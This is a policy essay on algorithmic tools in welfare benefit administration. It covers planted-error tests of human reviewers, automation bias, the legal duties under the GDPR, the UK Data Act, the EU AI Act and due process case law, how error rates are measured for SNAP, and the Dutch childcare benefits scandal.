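An agency can measure the catch rate *c* directly by planting errors. It takes a closed case, changes the names, inserts a mistake into the software's output and sends the case to a reviewer with her ordinary work. If the office in the right-hand column caught 18% of its planted errors, the agency could divide the office's 1.8% overrule rate by 18% and estimate that 10% of all drafts were wrong. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they were so obvious that staff caught 90% of them, the same calculation would give 2%, and the agency would wrongly conclude that the software rarely made mistakes.

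Another reason to plant errors is that people miss things more often when they rarely encounter them. In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, published in 2005, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Reviewers may likewise become less careful as a tool improves and its errors become rarer. Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had been steering itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

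No trial seems to have tested whether planted errors improve review in a benefits office. But the Los Angeles experiment shows that researchers can use deliberately wrong suggestions to measure how well caseworkers resist them. An agency would need about 90 planted cases to estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points. A referee who received one a week would need almost two years to see that many, so the method is better for judging an office than one person.

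If an agency plants errors, the system must block those decisions before they reach a claimant or change a payment. Staff should know about the practice and should learn soon afterwards which errors they missed. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would also address the complaint from Gaudeul's participants that they never heard how their decisions turned out.

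### Deciding first and slowing down

Other reviewers besides Elena's referee could record their own answer before seeing the tool's. The Los Angeles figures suggest that this would help a referee who has heard the witnesses more than a new caseworker facing an unfamiliar rule. On easy questions, 75% of unaided caseworkers were right, so their recorded answer would have conflicted with a wrong suggestion at least that often and given them a reason to look again. Only 22% were right on hard questions.

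Some direct evidence comes from outside government. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that force people to think before they accept a suggestion, by making them answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestion did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Staff satisfaction is therefore a bad way to choose between them, and an agency should expect requests to switch the extra step off.

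Tschiatschek and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Arguments on both sides may work better. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers judged a language model's answers more accurately when the model was wrong than people who did not see them. Elena's referee might benefit from a second draft that makes the best case for the opposite outcome, although she would then have two texts to check instead of one.

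Minimum review times have the least evidence behind them. The closest test is the waiting design in *To Trust or to Think*, which delayed the machine's suggestion rather than the reviewer's approval. A ten-minute minimum would stop a referee from approving drafts in seconds, but she could still open a draft, answer email for ten minutes and then sign. It would also delay simple cases, such as a missed deadline. An agency could instead select cases with unusually short review times for a second look, and set workloads based on how long proper reviews take in its own trials.

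## Which legal duties apply to which kind of tool

A single tool can be subject to all of the following rules or almost none. Some rules cover only decisions in which no person took a real part, so whether they apply can depend on how carefully an official reviews the program's output. Other duties arise when an agency uses AI for a purpose that the law lists as risky, decides against a claimant, or collects and combines data about the claimant's private life.

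### Decisions made solely by machine

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping Ana's benefit clearly has a legal effect. Benefit agencies mostly need the exception for decisions that EU or national law authorises, rather than those for contracts or consent, because a claimant has no contract with the agency and can't freely refuse consent if she needs the money.

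For automated decisions authorised by law, Article 22 of the GDPR requires only "suitable measures". The authorising law has to supply them, which leaves much of the protection to national parliaments. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 itself guarantees that the person can get a human to intervene, put her side of the case and contest the outcome. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards for every automated decision, but a preamble doesn't create rights by itself. Claimants in two EU countries could therefore have different rights to a human review.

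Automated decisions that use health data need a stronger justification. An agency must have Rosa's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law, as well as safeguards, before it can automatically refuse her disability claim.

#### The right to an explanation

People can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. The leading case on this problem is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit standing.

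The court reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.
2. The main purpose of this information is to let them give their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.
3. They therefore have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.
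4. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough.

When a company objects that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

An agency could meet this duty by telling Ana that her employer's wage figure for May was twice her own and put her over the limit. She would then know what to dispute. Sending her the equation behind her risk score would not be enough. Language models make the duty much harder to meet, because a generated ruling may give plausible reasons that don't describe what was "actually applied".

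The GDPR right to an explanation covers automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA judgment, these can include a score that another organisation almost always follows. If a caseworker really makes the decision, the claimant has to seek an explanation under another law.

#### The pending EU amendment

Article 22 of the GDPR is still in force as originally adopted, but the EU is negotiating changes to the regulation. The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

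Only a narrow change remained in June. The draft text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) clarifies that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Benefits rest on legislation, not contracts, so this would change little for claimants. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the two can negotiate only then, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament's committees have so far shown little interest in weakening the article. Their June draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier version, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

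#### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has already loosened its rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An agency may now make significant decisions by machine if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to health and other sensitive data.

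Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A referee who signs a draft without reading it has that opportunity, so her ruling would not count as automated under the intelligence services' test. But her involvement would be hard to call meaningful, so under the general test an agency that relied on her signature could be making automated decisions without the required safeguards.

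Nobody yet knows how much review counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026, and Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls it "relatively dense". Ministers can settle the question by regulation, with Parliament's approval. They could, for example, require that reviewers have time, independent evidence and the authority to disagree, or declare that a quick approval is enough.

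The DWP's advances model rates requests by risk, and an employee decides the high-risk ones without seeing the rating. Under the Act, that employee is probably involved in a meaningful way, so a refusal would not be solely automated. But the general rules cover any decision with a legal effect, good or bad, so the safeguards apparently apply to the automatic approval of low-risk requests if no person considers them.

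For law enforcement, which could include a benefits agency's criminal inquiries, the Act covers only *adverse* legal effects. It also lets the agency withhold the safeguards where this is necessary, for example, to avoid prejudicing the detection of a crime, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Until then, the claimant may go without money and not know why.

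### Uses on a legal list

The EU's AI Act starts with a system's purpose. Annex III, point 5(a), classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Frota attributes this classification to the effect on people's livelihoods, their dependence on the benefit and the difficulty of contesting such decisions. Having a caseworker sign the result does not by itself take a system out of this category.

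For a high-risk system, the main duties that bear on claimants are these:

- The developer must design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- The agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- Before first use, the agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights.
- It must tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
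- Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the output can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The last duty covers a gap in the GDPR because it applies even if a caseworker made the decision. If an AI summary left out page 612 and the examiner refused Rosa's claim, Rosa could at least learn that software had prepared the evidence.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by then may have longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarifies their grace period, which under the original Act ran until August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. An agency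 could therefore run an old and badly tested model for years after new ones must comply.

The amendment now allows developers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary, as Lewis Silkin notes. Previously only the developers of high-risk systems could do so. An agency that could not test its model by ethnicity because it lacked the data may now be able to use such data for that purpose.

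#### What the list leaves out

The AI Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A copy of Robodebt in an EU country would probably fall outside it, even if it raised many false debts. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions would still apply, because it covers programs whether or not they learned from data.

The Act also exempts AI on the list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a preparatory task or improves work that a person has already finished. Software like Insight, which checks a completed draft, might qualify. A summariser might too, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes evaluating their health. A tool that condenses Rosa's file to "can sit without difficulty" arguably evaluates her health. A developer who claims the exemption must document why and register the system, although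 the amendment reduced the information required for registration.

Risk scores profile people, but an agency could argue that choosing whom to check doesn't evaluate eligibility. However, the neighbouring entry, on credit scoring, expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud and the entry on benefits does not, which suggests that lawmakers meant to cover benefit fraud scores. A check is also often the first step towards reclaiming money, which supports the same reading.

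#### American and Canadian rules

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Uses presumed to be high-impact include deciding on federal benefits and detecting benefit fraud. Agencies had a year to introduce practices such as testing before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight and a route of appeal. The memorandum requires them to stop using a tool that doesn't comply, unless they grant a waiver. It binds the Social Security Administration but not the state agencies in Nevada or Michigan, which make many of the decisions that claimants face.

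Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more kinds of tools. It applies to federal systems that make an administrative decision *or a related assessment*, so it can cover a risk score that an official considers later. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. Higher levels require more outside review and fuller explanations, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. The directive does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

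### Adverse decisions, however made

Legal protections for benefit recipients predate machine learning tools. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not stop someone's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The recipient had to get notice of the reasons, a chance to present her case and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The court reasoned that a person with no other income could not survive while disputing a mistake.

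*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the duty depend on the circumstances. A man had lost his disability benefit without an earlier hearing, and the court weighed three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to reach a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would help
3. what the safeguard would cost the government

The court decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions rested largely on medical reports, so an oral hearing would do less to correct errors.

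The second factor makes a tool's error rate legally important. Suppose an agency plans to stop 1,000 payments because of alerts, and 300 of the alerts are wrong. If a $10 phone call before each suspension would catch 200 of those mistakes, the agency could spend $10,000 to keep 200 households from losing their income. Courts don't apply the test as arithmetic, but an agency would struggle to defend skipping the calls. It also couldn't make this comparison without measuring how often its alerts are wrong.

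Secrecy can violate due process as well. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged the formula that set their Medicaid budgets. The state had treated the formula as a trade secret, so people whose budgets fell could not find out why. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula arbitrarily deprived them of benefits and ordered changes. The plaintiffs did not have to show that a computer acted alone or that the formula counted as AI.

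Current recipients have stronger protection under these cases than new applicants, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same constitutional interest in a benefit. If a flag delays Ana's first payment, she may have to rely on deadlines in the statute instead.

British law reaches similar results through the duty to give reasons. Counsel explains that claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision that carries a right of appeal, so a decision nobody can explain is open to challenge. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make these decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for operating the computer. If officials exercise little control, a court might find that they have unlawfully delegated their power or "fettered" their discretion, which means following a fixed policy without considering the individual case. A caseworker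 who accepted every suggestion from a language model could be fettering their discretion in this way.

However, this duty requires an agency to give reasons for the outcome, not to describe the tools it used. If the agency writes to Rosa that the evidence shows no difficulty with sitting, it has given her a reason, but she still doesn't learn about the missing page. Ana gets no explanation if an agency picks her for a check and then approves her claim, because it has made no decision against her.

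### Interference with private life

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to Frota, it combined up to 17 government databases to produce risk scores for residents of low-income neighbourhoods, without telling them. Campaigners sued, and The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life.

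Linking so many records about people's lives interferes with their privacy, so the state had to justify it. The court accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", a finding about which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* expresses some disappointment. The court then considered whether the law struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. It held that the government had a special responsibility here because the technology was new and could seriously affect privacy.

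SyRI failed that test. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) reports that the court found too few safeguards and a "serious lack of transparency" about how the system worked. The court added that, without more information, the focus on poor neighbourhoods might amount to discrimination based on income or migrant status. Secrecy counted against the state because it prevented residents from defending themselves and the government from showing that the system was fair.

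SyRI only produced reports for officials to follow up. The court left open whether this counted as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a risk report significantly affected private life either way. Privacy law can therefore cover a score from the moment an agency calculates it, even if nobody loses a payment.

The Convention also binds the UK, even if its data protection law changes. The DWP's new bank account searches have an advantage over SyRI because an Act of Parliament describes them publicly and requires a person to consider the results. But they cover everyone on three benefits, whether or not they are suspected of anything, so a court could still ask whether the searches strike a fair balance between claimants' privacy and the public interest.

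Article 8 is a slow and expensive remedy. It took a coalition of organisations to challenge SyRI, and the people it scored could hardly have sued over a system they didn't know about. The judgment also doesn't forbid risk scores. A government could respond by publishing more about a system and adding safeguards, which would help claimants but leave the scoring in place.

### Whether scores, flags and summaries need more duties

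Scores, flags and summaries often escape the rules on automated decisions because a person acts afterwards. New Zealand's welfare standard has the same limit.

British agencies still have some duties at this stage. They must have "due regard" to equality in how they make decisions, and Counsel thinks this would be difficult to show if nobody considered equality when designing the algorithm. Claimants could also bring a discrimination case about the profiling itself. But neither duty requires the agency to tell Ana that a model flagged her.

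The main argument for going further is that these tools change outcomes. The Los Angeles caseworkers did much worse after a wrong suggestion than without one, although they made every decision themselves. Being selected also causes harm, such as a day without an advance or a demand for documents that ends in suspension if the letter gets lost. And a rule that applies only when nobody is involved gives an agency a reason to add a person who has no time to do anything. Frota wants agencies to assess the effects of such systems before using them, and to publish their variables, weights and decision rules where possible.

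Agencies have serious objections to applying the full set of duties to every tool that influences a caseworker. A search box could then need an impact assessment. Explaining the score behind each of the DWP's 1.4 million annual advances, at five minutes each, would take about 117,000 hours, or more than 70 staff-years, and most of the explanations would go to people who had already been paid. Detailed explanations could also help fraudsters, and strict rules for software alone might lead agencies to rely on caseworkers' hunches again.

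Explaining a decision to the person it affects is a useful remedy when a fact about that person is wrong, as with Ana's duplicate wages, but it is much less useful for a risk score, whose faults show up only in the results for many people.

This suggests extending only some duties. Testing, impact assessment and publication are done once per system, so they add little expense per claimant, and agencies should owe them for any tool that affects whom staff check or what evidence they see. Explanations and human reviews add expense in every case. Claimants should have a right to them when something happens to the claimant, including a delay or a demand for documents, whether or not the agency calls it a decision. A search box would need a basic test, while a model that delayed Ana's rent money would need much more, including an explanation and a human review.

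### What public registers add

None of these rights help people who don't know that a tool exists. A public register lists the systems an agency uses, with their purpose, supplier and owner, so that claimants, journalists and members of parliament know what to ask about. Residents scored by SyRI had no such register. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. It will also require exempted systems to be registered, which will let outsiders question a developer who has called a risky tool harmless.

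The British government's register uses a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is now mandatory for all departments. The Public Law Project, which is outside government, keeps its own list. Counsel reports that by September 2025 the project had found nine automated tools in welfare administration and rated six of them "low transparency" and three "medium". A minister told Parliament that year that the DWP had 38 automations in active use. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because many automations may only move data between systems, but outsiders can't check this without a complete register.

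The DWP's register entry for its advances model has 17 redacted fields, which shows how much a register can leave out. Readers learn that the model exists and who is responsible for it, but they can't work out how many honest people wait because of it. Where a redaction is justified, a regulator or auditor could still examine the redacted details in private and publish a conclusion.

A register also depends on the agency's description of its own tool. Spain's BOSCO case went further than a register by giving campaigners access to the code. For most tools, a more useful first step would be to add a field to the register stating what happens to a claimant if nobody acts on the output, because this also affects which laws apply.

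### The triggers and the tools

The table shows how the European rules apply to each kind of tool. The duties for adverse decisions follow the American and British cases. The AI Act column shows the legal position from December 2027.

| Tool | Decision made solely by machine | Use listed in the AI Act | Adverse decision, however made | Interference with private life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Only if the score largely settles the outcome | Probably, though an agency may dispute it for fraud checks | Covers a later refusal, not the choice of whom to check | Yes, from the moment of scoring |
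| Flag | Only if payment stops before anyone considers the case | Not if it is a fixed comparison; possibly if a trained model raises it | Covers a suspension, not the alert | Yes, especially if the agency matches everyone's records |
| Summary or suggestion | No, if the caseworker really decides | Possibly exempt as preparation, unless it profiles the claimant | Covers the decision, but the reasons need not mention the tool | Yes, but a fair balance is easier to show |
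| Decision by coded rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signed generated ruling | Depends on whether the official's part was meaningful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

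## Who answers for errors and how they are found and repaired

A claimant who uses her legal rights can get her own case corrected, but the same error may remain in thousands of other files. An agency that only responds to complaints may never look for it.

### One wrong decision or thousands

If an employer reports one month of a claimant's wages twice, an official can fix the problem by phoning the employer. But if the agency's own program counts every late payroll report as an extra month's wages, correcting one claimant's file leaves the other affected files wrong. A judge hearing that claimant's appeal would see the same duplicate entry either way, so somebody has to compare cases to find out which kind of error it is.

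| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | A wrong fact or misapplied rule in one person's case | Errors in cases that nobody appeals |
| Random quality samples | Common errors, including ones claimants haven't noticed | Rare errors, and people who gave up before applying |
| Outside audits | Gaps between the law, the code and daily practice | Faults that arise after the audit |
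| Ombudsmen | Unfair treatment that follows the agency's own rules | Problems that nobody brings to them |
| Complaint patterns | A new fault that many people notice at once | Faults that claimants can't see, such as a page missing from a summary |
| Alarms on enrolment | Large, sudden losses of benefits | Small or gradual losses |

Of these, only a random sample gives a reliable error rate. If reviewers re-examine 1,000 refusals chosen at random and find 100 wrong, the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. Enrolment figures arrive sooner but are much cruder. They would never have revealed Australia's unlawful cancellations, which numbered about 36 a month nationwide. Complaints are useful only if staff record the cause. Forty complaints filed under "income dispute" look unrelated until someone notices that they all began in the week of a software update.

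### Why appeals are a biased sample

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people. If 5% of them (50 people) appeal and 60% of those win, 30 get their benefits and 970 wrongful refusals stand. Even if everyone who appealed won, 950 would stand. These rates are invented, but most wrongful refusals will stand whenever few people appeal.

The cases that reach a judge are also unrepresentative. Suppose half of the 1,000 refusals rest on a wrong wage figure, which claimants can see in the letter, and half on a summary that left out a medical note. If 9% of the first group and 1% of the second appeal, the judge hears 45 wage cases and five summary cases. An agency that used appeals to set its priorities would conclude that wage errors were nine times as common, although each fault led to 500 refusals.

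Reversal rates can overstate or understate how often an agency wrongly refuses people. Suppose those 1,000 wrongful refusals were among 10,000 refusals, and 50 people whom the agency had correctly refused also appealed, bringing the total to 100 appeals. Judges overturn 30 of those refusals. The actual error rate is 10%, but a critic could report that 30% of contested refusals are wrong, and the agency could reply that judges overturn only 0.3% of its refusals.

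Real appeal rates vary widely. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written questions from the lower house of the Dutch parliament, reports that the rate at which parents seeking compensation for the childcare benefits scandal objected to the authorities' assessments fell from 24% to 17%. These parents had free legal help and tens of thousands of euros at stake, so most benefit claimants probably object less often. According to the campaigners, South Africa's tribunal receives a million appeals a month and rejects 99% of them.

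An agency can use each reversal on appeal to look for other cases with the same error. In the example, three people win their appeals because a summary omitted a medical note. If the agency traces the omission to the tool and searches for other files with the same gap, it can reach the other 497 people without waiting for them to appeal.

### An error rate that leaves out wrongful denials

The choice of error measure affects what agencies ask their software to do. In SNAP, the US food assistance programme, reviewers check a random sample of households that receive benefits. The main result is

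payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / benefits issued

USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion, with overpayments accounting for 9.28 percentage points. The rate excludes households that the state wrongly refuses or cuts off, because they receive no payment.

Under a federal law passed in July 2025, a high payment error rate in SNAP can cost a state large sums. From October 2027, a state will pay none of the cost of benefits if its rate is below 6%, 5% if the rate is from 6% to just under 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), from a think tank that opposes the law, argues that the law rewards states for making food aid harder to get.

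A hypothetical state pays 100,000 eligible households an average of $200 a month. The average payment error is $10 for the 80,000 households with steady incomes and $60 for the other 20,000, whose working hours change every week. The state buys a tool that correctly identifies the households with changing hours, and it demands extra documents from all of them. Half can't produce the documents in time and lose their benefits, although they still qualify.

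| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households paid | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Benefits issued per month | $20 million | $18 million |
| Payment errors per month | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Payment error rate | 10% | 7.8% |
| State's share of benefits | 15%, or $3 million | 5%, or $0.9 million |
| Food aid wrongly withheld per month | None | $2 million |

The state has removed the households whose benefits are hardest to calculate, which saves $2.1 million a month but makes no payment more accurate. An error rate that counted the withheld benefits as errors and included them in the total would rise from 10% to 17% ($3.4 million out of $20 million).

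The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes a separate review of cases in which states denied, ended or suspended benefits. In 2023, reviewers found at least one fault in 44.5% of these cases, up from 23% in 2016. Many of the faults were late or unclear notices, but in 17% of cases the decision itself was inaccurate. The agency doesn't report how many of these households would have qualified, so 17% is not quite a rate of wrongful denial. Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that states face no comparable penalty for these errors.

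The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists state figures for denials, which can be very different from the payment figures.

| State | Payment error rate, 2025 | Share of benefits due in the first year | Faults in denials and terminations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 3.85% | None | 18.40% |
| Kentucky | 4.70% | None | 41.01% |
| Iowa | 5.34% | None | 45.70% |
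| Massachusetts | 12.49% | 15% | 21.08% |
| Maryland | 13.08% | 15% | 26.89% |
| Georgia | 15.21% | None (delayed) | 82.30% |

The figures come from different years, and a state can do well on both measures, as Idaho does. But Massachusetts faces a bill of about $350 million, while Iowa, with more than twice its rate of faulty refusals, owes nothing. Georgia won't be charged in the first year because the law delays the charge for the states with the worst rates. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, so it may no longer qualify for that delay and may owe about $100 million.

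New Jersey's improvement also supports the law's defenders, who can argue that states had tolerated high error rates for years. Payment errors hurt families too, who usually have to repay an overpayment even if the state caused it. But a state can lower its error rate either by calculating benefits better or by paying fewer of the difficult cases, and the rate alone doesn't show which it did.

This should affect how officials judge the tools in Michigan and Nevada. Michigan's payment error rate of 9.89% would cost it about $300 million a year, and a rise to 10% would add roughly $150 million. Nevada, at 6.22%, could avoid paying about $50 million by getting just below 6%. Both states use software to look for payment errors, and they should report what happened to the families it flagged, including how many lost benefits over missing paperwork, alongside the errors it prevented. New Mexico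 already tracks payment accuracy, faulty denials and delays together in its Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*.

### Arizona and alarms on enrolment

The number of people receiving SNAP in Arizona fell by more than half in the ten months after the law passed. The state had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, then demanded more documents. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that some applicants needed a signed statement from someone confirming that they lived alone. *SNAP cuts in Arizona tied to missed DES phone interviews* (Sanchez, 2026) connects the fall to dropped calls and missed interviews. The state says it has re-enrolled more than 84,000 people since April, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona SNAP Recipients Say They Were Cut Off Despite Meeting Eligibility* (2026).

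No source attributes this drop in enrolment to an algorithm, but faulty software could cause a similar one. Enrolment figures would reveal it within weeks, but quality reviews take far longer. USDA will not finalise payment error rates for the year that ended in September 2026 until June 2027.

A fall in enrolment doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. National SNAP enrolment dropped by more than 4.5 million, and ABC15's *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the losses to new work rules and stricter eligibility checks as well as backlogs. People excluded by the new rules lost their benefits lawfully.

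An alarm therefore has to track case closures separately by reason. Suppose closures for missed interviews in one county double from 500 to 1,000 in the month after a phone system update. Staff could call 100 of those households at random. If 40 still qualify, about 400 households have probably lost food aid wrongly, and the agency should restore their benefits while it investigates. It should also track the number of unfinished applications. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants fails because of the process rather than ineligibility.

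### How every check failed in the Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax authority advances working parents an allowance towards childcare costs and checks it later. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose applications for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The country's data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

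Caseworkers were supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but its high scores came with no explanation. A separate team investigated childminding agencies and treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. Officials stopped payments without assessing parents individually, or because a single document was missing.

The repayment rules then turned small faults into ruinous debts. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €10,000, received an allowance of €8,000 and had to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove she had paid only €1,800, the authority would reclaim the full €8,000 over the €200 shortfall. A quality review would have counted the demand as correct because the demand followed the authority's reading of the law.

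When parents went to court, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the same all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, parents could win an appeal by showing that a fact was wrong, but not by arguing that the rule was unjust.

Two people outside the appeals process saw the problem in 2017. The national ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, which he had no power to order. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. Australian officials had similarly ignored their lawyers' advice on income averaging in 2014.

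Parliament had passed the law and demanded tougher action on fraud. Ministers later gave it incomplete answers about the results, but a few members and journalists kept asking. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, but the same prime minister returned to office after the election.

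These checks failed together because they were not independent. Caseworkers started from the model's risk flags, judges from the authority's interpretation, and members of parliament from what ministers told them. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe add in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* that political pressure for efficiency and action against fraud in the early 2010s helped to cause the scandal. They see the emphasis on efficiency returning, now because of AI. The government has since appointed a supervisor for algorithms, but it had no formal powers of its own when they studied it.

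#### Compensation by late 2026

By the end of 2025, the authorities had assessed all applications for compensation, more than 69,000 in total, according to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. Government answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) show that 60% received exactly that sum and that the average was about €40,400. The state had paid these parents just over €1.7 billion, which implies that there were roughly 42,000 of them. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion.

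Parents can also claim for further damage, such as lost income or the forced sale of a home, but these claims are badly delayed. Palmen now oversees this process as state secretary. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, she reported more than 20,000 such claims by June and expected about 26,000 in the end. The original committee would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to process them, and the government aims to finish by the end of 2027.

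Parents can now describe their losses to the foundation SGH or enter them on a government website. Four in five choose SGH, although an offer can come within a month through the website and takes three times as long through SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675. At the current rate, the roughly 7,250 claims open in July would alone take two years, well past the target.

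The courts have not been able to speed this up. Dutch law lets people claim penalty payments when an agency decides late, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer gave agencies an incentive. Palmen accepted that the system had not complied with the law. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the state secretary about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other courts follow it, many more people could have a claim.

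### The official, the agency or the designers

When a decision that involved software is wrong, people usually hold one of three parties responsible: the official who signed it, the agency, or whoever designed the system. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of all three views.

Blaming the official places responsibility on a named person who made a choice. Some Dutch caseworkers stopped payments without looking at the parent's own circumstances, and it is fair to hold them accountable for that. But a caseworker who received a high-risk file couldn't know that nationality had raised the score, and she had no power to change the repayment rule.

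*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist of technology Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger of this answer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures in the same way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The plane's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over within seconds, though they had little practice flying manually at high altitude. Much of the public discussion centred on pilot error.

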